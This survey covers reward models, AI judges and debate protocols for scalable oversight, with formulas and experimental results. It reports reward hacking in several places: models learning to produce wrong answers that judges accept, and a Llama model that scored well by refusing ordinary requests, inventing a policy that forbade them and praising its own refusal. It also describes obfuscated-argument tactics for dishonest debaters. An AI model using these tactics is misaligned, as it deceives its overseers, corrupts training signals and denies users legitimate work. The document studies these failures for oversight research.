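Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to train a better reward model. Their reward model writes a critique of two answers and then picks one. It can pick correctly by chance half the time, and training that rewards only the choice will then reinforce a bad critique. Of their 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 came with human critiques. A helper model learned from these to list the points that a good critique should cover, and then marked the reward model's critiques on all the pairs:

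q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique gets right, u is the number it omits, and e is the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets four points right and omits two scores 0.80. If it gets those two wrong instead, it scores 0.67. The reward model receives this score only when it also picks the better answer.

The extra credit reduced the share of correct choices that rested on unreliable critiques from 26% to 17%, as judged by GPT-5.5. It also improved the models trained on the reward. One model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 84.8% to 83.7% after training with an ordinary reward model of this type, but rose from 84.8% to 87.1% after training with EnGRICH.

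An agent can also learn to judge its own helpers. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents that hand sub-tasks to copies of themselves. Before delegating a sub-task, the agent writes a weighted list of success criteria that it cannot change later. When the copy finishes, the same model marks the result against the list. The weighted total becomes the copy's reward, and unfinished work scores zero.

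The agent could learn to write criteria that its own work easily meets. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues ran the same sub-task several times and used an outside check to identify which attempts succeeded. They rewarded the agent for criteria that scored the successes above the failures. On two sets of tasks in simulated text environments, the method beat earlier recursive agents by 5.4 and 13.1 points on average. Training on the agent's own marks also worked better than using the outside judge's marks directly. Self-marking with untrained criteria helped little and inconsistently.

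### When a judge rewards plausible answers

These methods tie the critic to correct answers, human critiques or checked outcomes. Many developers instead use an AI judge that sees only the question and the proposed answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such a judge's verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers, and training made the accepted answers more likely. Zhou also compared each final answer with the correct one, but neither the judge nor the training process used this check.

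| Measure | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Answers that are correct | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 0.65 | 0.91 |

The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right, and without the hidden check it would have seemed to improve greatly. When Zhou repeated the training with rewards for correct answers, the judge's verdicts did not become inflated, so training on the judge had caused the inflation.

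The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected.

The gap can never be larger than 1 − accuracy, so a model that is usually right has little room to exploit the judge. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. The problem is therefore worst on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are often the ones people most need help judging.

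Other judges did not solve the problem. A larger Qwen model accepted 77% of the wrong answers after training, up from 57%. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the model learned to fool all three judges at once, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

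Making the judge commit to its own answer helped. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but one that had to write down its own answer first accepted only 1%. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself. On programming problems, the same rule made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method therefore works only when the judge can do the task, and it also requires answers that a program can compare exactly.

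### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons at length before giving a score is harder to fool. They used general requests, such as writing an essay. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to agree with it. They then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores.

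With judges that scored immediately, the trained models reached almost the highest possible reward, but the large model's scores for them eventually fell. Bigger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the large model's scores rose as well, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal. The same strategy worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. The model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5.

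The researchers rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave high scores. A stronger judge therefore can't safely replace a hidden check, because the model being trained may have learned to fool that judge too.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the difference either. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the large model, one judge that scored immediately reached 89.7 and a reasoning judge reached 89.3. Models trained on these two judges behaved quite differently, because training produces outputs that the test set does not contain.

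### What to measure during training

The most useful precaution is to set aside some questions with known answers, never use them for rewards, and regularly compare the judge's pass rate on them with true accuracy. The clearest warning is a pass rate that rises while accuracy stays flat.

The trainer should also track how many wrong answers the judge accepts, separately from how many correct ones it accepts. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted nearly all correct answers throughout, so testing it only on correct answers would not have revealed the problem.

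Zhou also gives a warning score that can be checked before training, calculated by multiplying the share of wrong answers the judge accepts by the share of all answers that are wrong. For Qwen3-4B this was 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. Higher scores were associated with larger gaps after training. The score indicates only relative risk, and outcomes also depend on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of five training runs went wrong, so one clean run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

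Averages can hide a problem in one category of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions from memory or decline to answer. One judge wrongly rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, but its overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal this. Trainers therefore need results for each category, including small ones.

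Essays and large programs have no answer key, but the trainer can test a judge or critic by planting known flaws, as Saunders and McAleese did, and counting how many it finds. The trainer also needs to count false reports on sound work, because a critic that objects to everything will find every planted flaw.

People should also read some of the outputs, especially after a sudden improvement. In the experiments with reasoning judges, the large model's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then jumped. Llama's invented policies appeared consistently in the about 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues read, so even a small sample would have revealed them.

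## Designing a debate: the rules and what has been proved about them

A judge who sees only an answer may reward mistakes that look right. Debate adds a second model that earns reward by exposing those mistakes, and lets the first model reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training models on questions that people cannot judge directly.

### The game

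1. Two debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

One model can play both sides, which keeps them equally strong. After training, developers can take the answer from step 2 and skip the debate.

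Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii, because a debater who abandons an answer loses. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

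The judge never hears most of the relevant facts, such as which place has better beaches in a debate about where to go on vacation. A debater needs to expose only one flaw to win, even if the opponent's other points are good. Debaters may answer that nobody can settle the question, but they have to defend that answer too. If judges accept it too easily, debaters will give it every time.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model trained to win debates should learn to be honest. They treated this as a claim to test, and began with a small game about images. One worry was that a judge may cling to a false statement that matches what they already believe.

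### Why one line of argument can be enough

A counting problem shows how a short debate can settle a question with a very large answer. Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, but there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half.

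| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime and finds that it is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false half to pick. The full tree contains 31 claims, but the judge did only four additions and tested one number. A debate about all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) would take 100 rounds.

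The single path is good evidence because Bob chose it. A judge who picked halves at random would reach the number 15 only once in 16 tries.

The same reasoning covers a large class of problems called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is one example. A standard theorem says that every yes-or-no question in PSPACE can take the form

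∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question and H is a quick check that the judge can do. Alice chooses the values after "there is" (∃) and Bob chooses those after "for every" (∀). If the formula is true, Alice has a good reply to anything Bob does. If it is false, Bob has a good reply to anything Alice does. One game between perfect players therefore gives the right answer. A judge with the same computing power but no debaters could solve only the much easier problems in the class P.

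Amplification can also reach PSPACE by splitting questions deeply enough, but it may need more levels than debate. For example, amplification needs about ten levels of pairwise comparisons to choose among 1,000 holiday destinations, whereas in a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if he can.

The theorem assumes that both players are perfect and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. In the large version of the counting problem, Bob would have to know how many primes lie in a range of more than 10²⁹ numbers. The halving method also fails when the steps involve chance. Alice could choose a slightly lucky outcome at every step of a simulation, making each step look plausible even though the final result was extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues called these theoretical results analogies and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

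### Cross-examination and the judge's effort

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters often used a vague term early on and later gave it whatever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent can later question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of each statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. In the human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered in place of a copy.

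Cross-examination also lets the judge skip nearly everything the debaters write. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits a judge has to read. They describe a computation as a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate where she made a mistake, and the judge checks that gate. For s gates, the judge reads at most

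log₂(s) + 3 bits.

With 2²⁰ gates (about a million), Bob needs 20 bits to identify one. The judge then reads three more bits, the gate's two inputs and the output Alice claimed, for a total of 23. Doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit. No other rules could do much better, because if the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, and checking at random saves at most about three of them.

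This counts only what the judge reads, and Alice still writes more than a million bits. In this model, the debaters also have unlimited computing power. They need only run the computation in the million-gate example, but extending the result to all of PSPACE relies on that unlimited power. Everyone must know the exact network in advance, and no such network exists for a question like whether a contract is fair.

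The judge must also be right about whichever gate Bob chooses. If a judge always misreads one gate in 100,000, a million-gate computation contains about ten such gates, and a dishonest Bob needs to find only one to defeat an honest Alice.

More checks do not necessarily solve this problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who checks one model's claim step by step and sometimes makes mistakes. When a claim must pass every check, the person rejects more false claims but also more true ones, as in Ought's film-review experiment.

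### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found another problem that their new rules did not fix. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

In a debate with Bob, Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to its square root into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these four claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. Each time he picks a range, she divides it into four again. After ten rounds, the chance that his chosen range contains the factor is about one in a million.

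Bob might escape in this case by explaining to the judge why factors are so hard to find. The physics debates offered no such easy explanation, and Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for the arguments. To defend a false claim F, choose some other claim A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argue:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false; if A is false, it is the first. An opponent who knows that F is false but is unsure about A does not know which statement to attack. Alice can defend each statement in the same way, which gives four statements with one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

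The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may also have many steps and fail if any one of them is wrong. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the opposing debater says it contains a mistake but cannot point to it. An expert may sense that the dishonest argument approaches the problem in a strange way, but that sense comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to convey to a judge in a debate.

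This makes the PSPACE result much less promising, because it relied on Bob always knowing where to look. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can reliably defend only arguments that are short enough to search in full or robust enough to hold despite a few mistakes. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into sub-questions that the model cannot answer.

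### Writing out the whole argument: doubly-efficient debate

One reply is to allow only arguments the debaters can search in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which Alice carries out a task and writes down every step. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, consulting a person if it requires human judgement. Bob can find any false step by redoing the task himself.

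If the task takes T steps, each honest debater needs work proportional to about T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. In principle, if a model drafts contracts, people could supervise it by judging a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol allows their judgements to vary. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude the badly flawed ones.

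1. At each step, Alice gives the probability that a person would say yes. For example, she might say there is a 75% chance that a person would call a certain study flawed.
2. The debaters each supply a random number. The two numbers together decide whether the step counts as a yes or a no, with the probability Alice gave. Neither debater can fix the outcome, which deals with the problem of lucky steps in a simulation.
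3. Bob can stop the debate if he disputes one of Alice's probabilities. The judge then puts that question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure.
4. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's final result stands.

The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes both kinds of error rarer.

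This guarantee holds only if the result is not too sensitive to changes in the human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result can shift by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves little when K is close to the square root of T.

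A fixed number of judgements can still be enormous. At the disputed step, the published protocol asks for

192 × (150K)² × ln 100

judgements, which is about 20 million when K = 1. A version of the proof that the researchers checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, uses different constants. Either way, the result concerns how the cost grows and is not a practical budget.

The larger restriction is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end. For a large program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works before anyone had raised an objection. Some answers may have no such explanation of manageable length. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately.

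Two debaters may not always be necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used competing models because the main theorems about checking a single untrusted model fail when the task involves human judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since presented single-model protocols for some of these tasks.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw: prover-estimator debate

The other reply is to keep splitting claims into parts but stop requiring Bob to find the false one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have Alice, the prover, make claims and split them up, while Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true.

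1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it. At the lowest level, a person judges the claim directly.

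In each round, Alice's average reward is

weight × a × (v − p)

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and v is the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. In the last round, v is the human verdict. The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9. Alice says this is too high and splits the claim into two parts, both of which must be true. If Bob treats the parts as independent and gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole claim has a probability of 0.64. For spotting the inconsistency, Alice gains the difference, 0.26, times the weight.

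In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob is certain that it has a factor, so he gives each of the four ranges a 25% chance of containing it, which is consistent with his first estimate. If Alice picks a range and says that his 75% for "no factor here" is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four, so on average she gains nothing. Bob no longer needs to find the factor, as long as Alice cannot find it either.

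The protocol works for honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The lower ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any single subclaim.

| Argument whose parts are all true, except where noted | ρ |
|---|---|
| Four subclaims, any three of which are enough | 2 |
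| Four subclaims, all of which are necessary | 4 |
| Most studies find that a drug works, with two-thirds in favour | 4 |
| A proof with 100 steps, all of which are necessary | 100 |

In the drug example, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority. A single wrong step is enough to break the proof, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to fail.

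Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for a debate with d levels of splitting. If Alice is honest, can answer all the subclaims and has a stable argument, her average payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to at most

(share of her answers that are correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η (eta) is a small margin. Alice therefore earns more by answering more questions correctly. The weights grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so a dishonest Bob loses more when his estimates finally clash with the truth than he gained earlier.

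Bob needs more computing power than Alice, though not vastly more if the splits are small. The amount he needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and over a billion for ten. Bob also needs more computing power when the margin η is smaller.

The first published version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. A corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the definition given here.

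When an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many of its parts, even if the argument is correct. This is a safer error than accepting a wrong argument, but it means the protocol may reject sound mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical claims and using debate for the rest. The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, so a particular verdict can be wrong. Researchers have since tried training models with this kind of debate, but they cannot learn from the theory which real questions have stable arguments that a model can find.

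### Learning what convinces the judge

A game that rewards honesty under perfect play may still be hard to learn. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's rule in advance. In each round, a proposer answers a question and argues for the answer, and a critic replies. Both debaters then see the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count the proposer's wrong answers over T rounds.

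In the usual formulation, the proposer loses a point when the judge rejects its answer, and the critic loses a point when the judge accepts it. Training each debater to maximize its worst-case score gives the critic no incentive to object. The critic's worst case is a proposer who always gives the right answer with an argument nobody can refute. The critic then loses all T rounds whatever it does, so every strategy, including never objecting, has the same worst-case score.

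Lechner and colleagues show the consequences with one question that has two possible answers. The proposer can support its answer with either of two arguments. One argument is decisive and leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the critic says. If the proposer uses the other, the judge accepts whichever answer the critic names. Neither debater knows which argument is decisive.

If the critic always agrees with the proposer, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument still wins, so it has no reason to change and repeats the mistake every round. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting this way. On average, over 1,000 rounds, it therefore gives at least 250 wrong answers but loses at most 1.5 rounds. A developer who saw only the verdicts would think that training had gone very well.

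The problem disappears in this example if the critic minimises *regret*, which is the number of rounds it lost minus the number it could not have won. The critic is then penalised for agreeing with a wrong answer but not for losing to an irrefutable argument. A critic that always names the opposite answer has no regret. Against this critic, the proposer loses whenever it gives a wrong combination of answer and argument, and it makes at most 1.5 mistakes in total on average.

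More generally,

wrong answers ≤ proposer's regret + critic's regret.

In the proof, the proposer's answer is always correct in a round that the critic could not have won, so mistakes can happen only in rounds the critic could have won. One debater loses each round, so the number of such rounds equals the two debaters' total losses minus the number of rounds the critic could not have won. This difference is the sum of the debaters' regrets, because a proposer who knew the judge's rule would never lose.

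This bound helps only if both debaters can keep their regret low. In another example, debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half the rounds, while two debaters who work together to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest exploring cooperation between debaters, but cooperation is difficult to reward safely. Their cooperative debaters both aim to make few mistakes, and nobody can measure mistakes without knowing the correct answers. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and rejected the idea for a related reason. Without an independent test of honesty, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

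Wrong verdicts also do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples. Suppose the best cooperative debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then in some cases any debaters will make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning, the share of wrong predictions can eventually fall to about the share of wrong labels, but in debate it may stay well above the judge's error rate however long training continues.

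## Choosing a judge and a debate format: what the experiments found

The guarantees for debate assume that the judge gets the final check right. Researchers have tested real judges on debates between people, existing models or search programs that were not trained to win.

It is hard to tell whether a judge is right when people cannot easily check the answer. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage, for example by hiding evidence from the judge, using a smaller model as the judge, or choosing topics the judge knows little about.

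The experiments compare debate with two simpler arrangements. In direct answering, the judge answers without help. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer unopposed, sometimes taking questions from the judge. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where a model likewise has only to win over the judge.

### What the judge can see

Irving and colleagues ran the first test of debate in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program trained to name a digit from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole picture, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% after a debate. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

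This compared debate only with random pixels. A 2026 replication added consultancy and pictures of clothing and everyday objects. It divided each picture into 36 cells and let the judge see four. Against a judge trained only on random cells, a consultant that searched harder for persuasive cells gave the right answer less often, by 3 to 23 points across six sets of pictures, because it found rare combinations that fooled the judge. Debate avoided most of this loss because an opponent chose half the cells. But debate was never more than 2.9 points ahead of averaging the judge's answers over all random choices of cells.

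The researchers then trained judges on the cells that each game produced. On digits, a judge that saw only the cells, as in the 2018 experiment, reached 96% with a consultant's cells and at most 92% after a debate. When the judge could also see which digits the agents claimed, consultancy and the best debates both reached 94%. The opponent had mainly protected judges without this training from tricks. Much of the 2018 gain may have come from seeing better-chosen pixels, which a single helper could have provided.

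Later experiments used reading tests. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people an argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people's answers more accurate. A follow-up the same year added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments.

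Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters were people who could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used models as debaters and showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

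Debate has an advantage when the judge cannot see the evidence, because a quotation can settle the question. Suppose one debater claims that a character sold her house because she needed money, and the other quotes a line in which she turns down a loan because she is already rich. The judge could not have found that line but knows it is real. In consultancy, the judge might never see it. Debate helps here because two readers with opposite interests search the text. A judge who could read the story would need much less help, so these results do not show that debate helps people follow reasoning that is too hard for them.

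In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed when the judge saw everything, as in mathematics and coding tasks.

Giving the judge a little more knowledge may not help either. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment in which an honest and a dishonest debater argued before a smaller model that was given varying amounts of knowledge about invented subjects. The paper reports that a limited ability to check claims could make the judge's verdicts worse.

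### Who chooses the sides

In many experiments, the researcher tells the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. This makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. Suppose the consultant is a model that would choose the right answer to 90% of questions. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer would be right 90% of the time if the model chose its own side, but only 50% of the time if the researcher assigned sides at random. Debate's lead over assigned consultancy may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline.

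Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. When they assigned sides to the models, debate beat consultancy on every task. When the models chose their own answers, wrong answers convinced the judge less often in debate.

A comment on the forum post about this study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, proposes a harder test of consultancy. The consultant would write eight arguments for each of two answers and submit the one that the judge finds most convincing. This would show whether the most convincing argument is usually true, although it assumes that the consultant can predict the judge perfectly.

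Letting both debaters choose their own answers can also leave them with no reason to argue. In one version of the 2026 image game, both agents named a digit before revealing the last cells. They often named the same one, and then neither gained anything by revealing useful cells. A judge who saw only the cells scored 58%, no better than with random cells. When the opponent named its digit after all the cells were visible, the judge scored up to 88%.

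In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that experiments designed around debate do not generalise to other oversight methods. They propose measuring how much more an agent earns by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge, which can be calculated for any method.

### When the judge has to check the critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both of these advantages for debate. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen. In debate, a proposer solved the problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. Both argued for their positions over two rounds, and then the judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer argued alone.

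The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids. Accuracy would have flattered a judge who approved everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is 70% accurate without catching a single mistake. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

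F1 = 2h / (2h + a + m)

where h is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, a is the number of wrong ones it approves, and m is the number of correct ones it rejects. A matching score measures how well the judge identifies wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.41.

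The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1, which is scored from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code on an example.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
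| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are small enough to be chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone, so it had nothing useful to add. The judges also checked less once a critic had joined, and often repeated what the debaters had written. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge tests what the critic says. The same two pairs failed both requirements, so the experiment cannot show how much each matters. Another model produced the checking rates by reading the transcripts, and no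 human verified them.

A more familiar measure, whether a model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict which models' debates helped. All five debater models were better at checking, including the two whose debates did not help.

In the three successful pairs, judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Mistaken approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while mistaken rejections changed by less than three points. Mistaken approvals are the more important error to reduce if the verdicts will serve as rewards, because they reward the model for bad work.

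The gain also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pair with the larger Qwen model, consultancy rose from 69 to 81 points, but debate rose only from 83 to 84. Simpler instructions for the original judge also improved consultancy and halved debate's lead, to 7.3 points. The original instructions had biased the judge so heavily toward finding fault that it rejected correct solutions. With both changes, debate led by 1.9 points, which could have been chance.

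Extra computing power does not explain the gain on code, because adding a second independent consultant made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

### A check to run before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a sample of the intended task. In practice, a developer could do this as follows:

1. Collect solutions of known correctness, including plenty of wrong ones. The sample should not be tiny. With 120 puzzles, the plausible range for Gemini's gain was still 6 to 23 points.
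2. Check the answer key.
3. Have the judge mark the solutions alone, with the best instructions available.
4. Have the critic mark the same solutions. If it does no better than the judge, find a better critic or do without one.
5. Show the judge the critic's objections. Count mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections separately, and read some verdicts to see whether the judge tested the objections.

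The second step matters because debaters may be right when the answer key is wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to flaws in the tasks. One task required a list of dates that included both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the hidden test required nine. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

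The critic can also invent flaws. It objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of the programming debates but in less than 2% of the puzzle debates. The critic can easily make a false account of what code does plausible to a judge who cannot run it, but the judge can check a false puzzle rule against several examples.

This check needs some answers that people already know. Elasky and colleagues did not test essays, research plans or other work without a clear right answer.

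### How many turns to allow

In the successful pairs, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. Judges who saw only that assessment agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the smaller Qwen pair, leaving out the later speeches also halved the text the models had to process.

Longer debates can change a judge's verdicts without improving them. The later speeches led the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, to change 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections, but its score did not improve. In the 2026 image game, two turns worked better than four in nearly every version.

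A developer who needs a single verdict on a short task can therefore start with one answer and one independent critique. Longer exchanges may still be useful for work that is too large to judge at once, since the formal protocols use extra turns to narrow a large claim to one small step. Elasky and colleagues' debaters argued in ordinary prose without such rules. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this looser format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

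### People or models as judges

Most recent experiments use a weaker model in place of a human judge because it is cheaper. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both kinds of judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and then lost interest.

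Judges chose the statement they thought was correct, read a debate and chose again. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The human experiments produced 507 decisions, but the main comparison uses only the 92 people who each read one debate. Before reading, 38 of them (41.3%) chose correctly. Afterwards, 53 (57.6%) did, because 19 people corrected a mistake and four abandoned a correct answer.

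Among 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, 41 were right before and 39 afterwards. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than after a debate.

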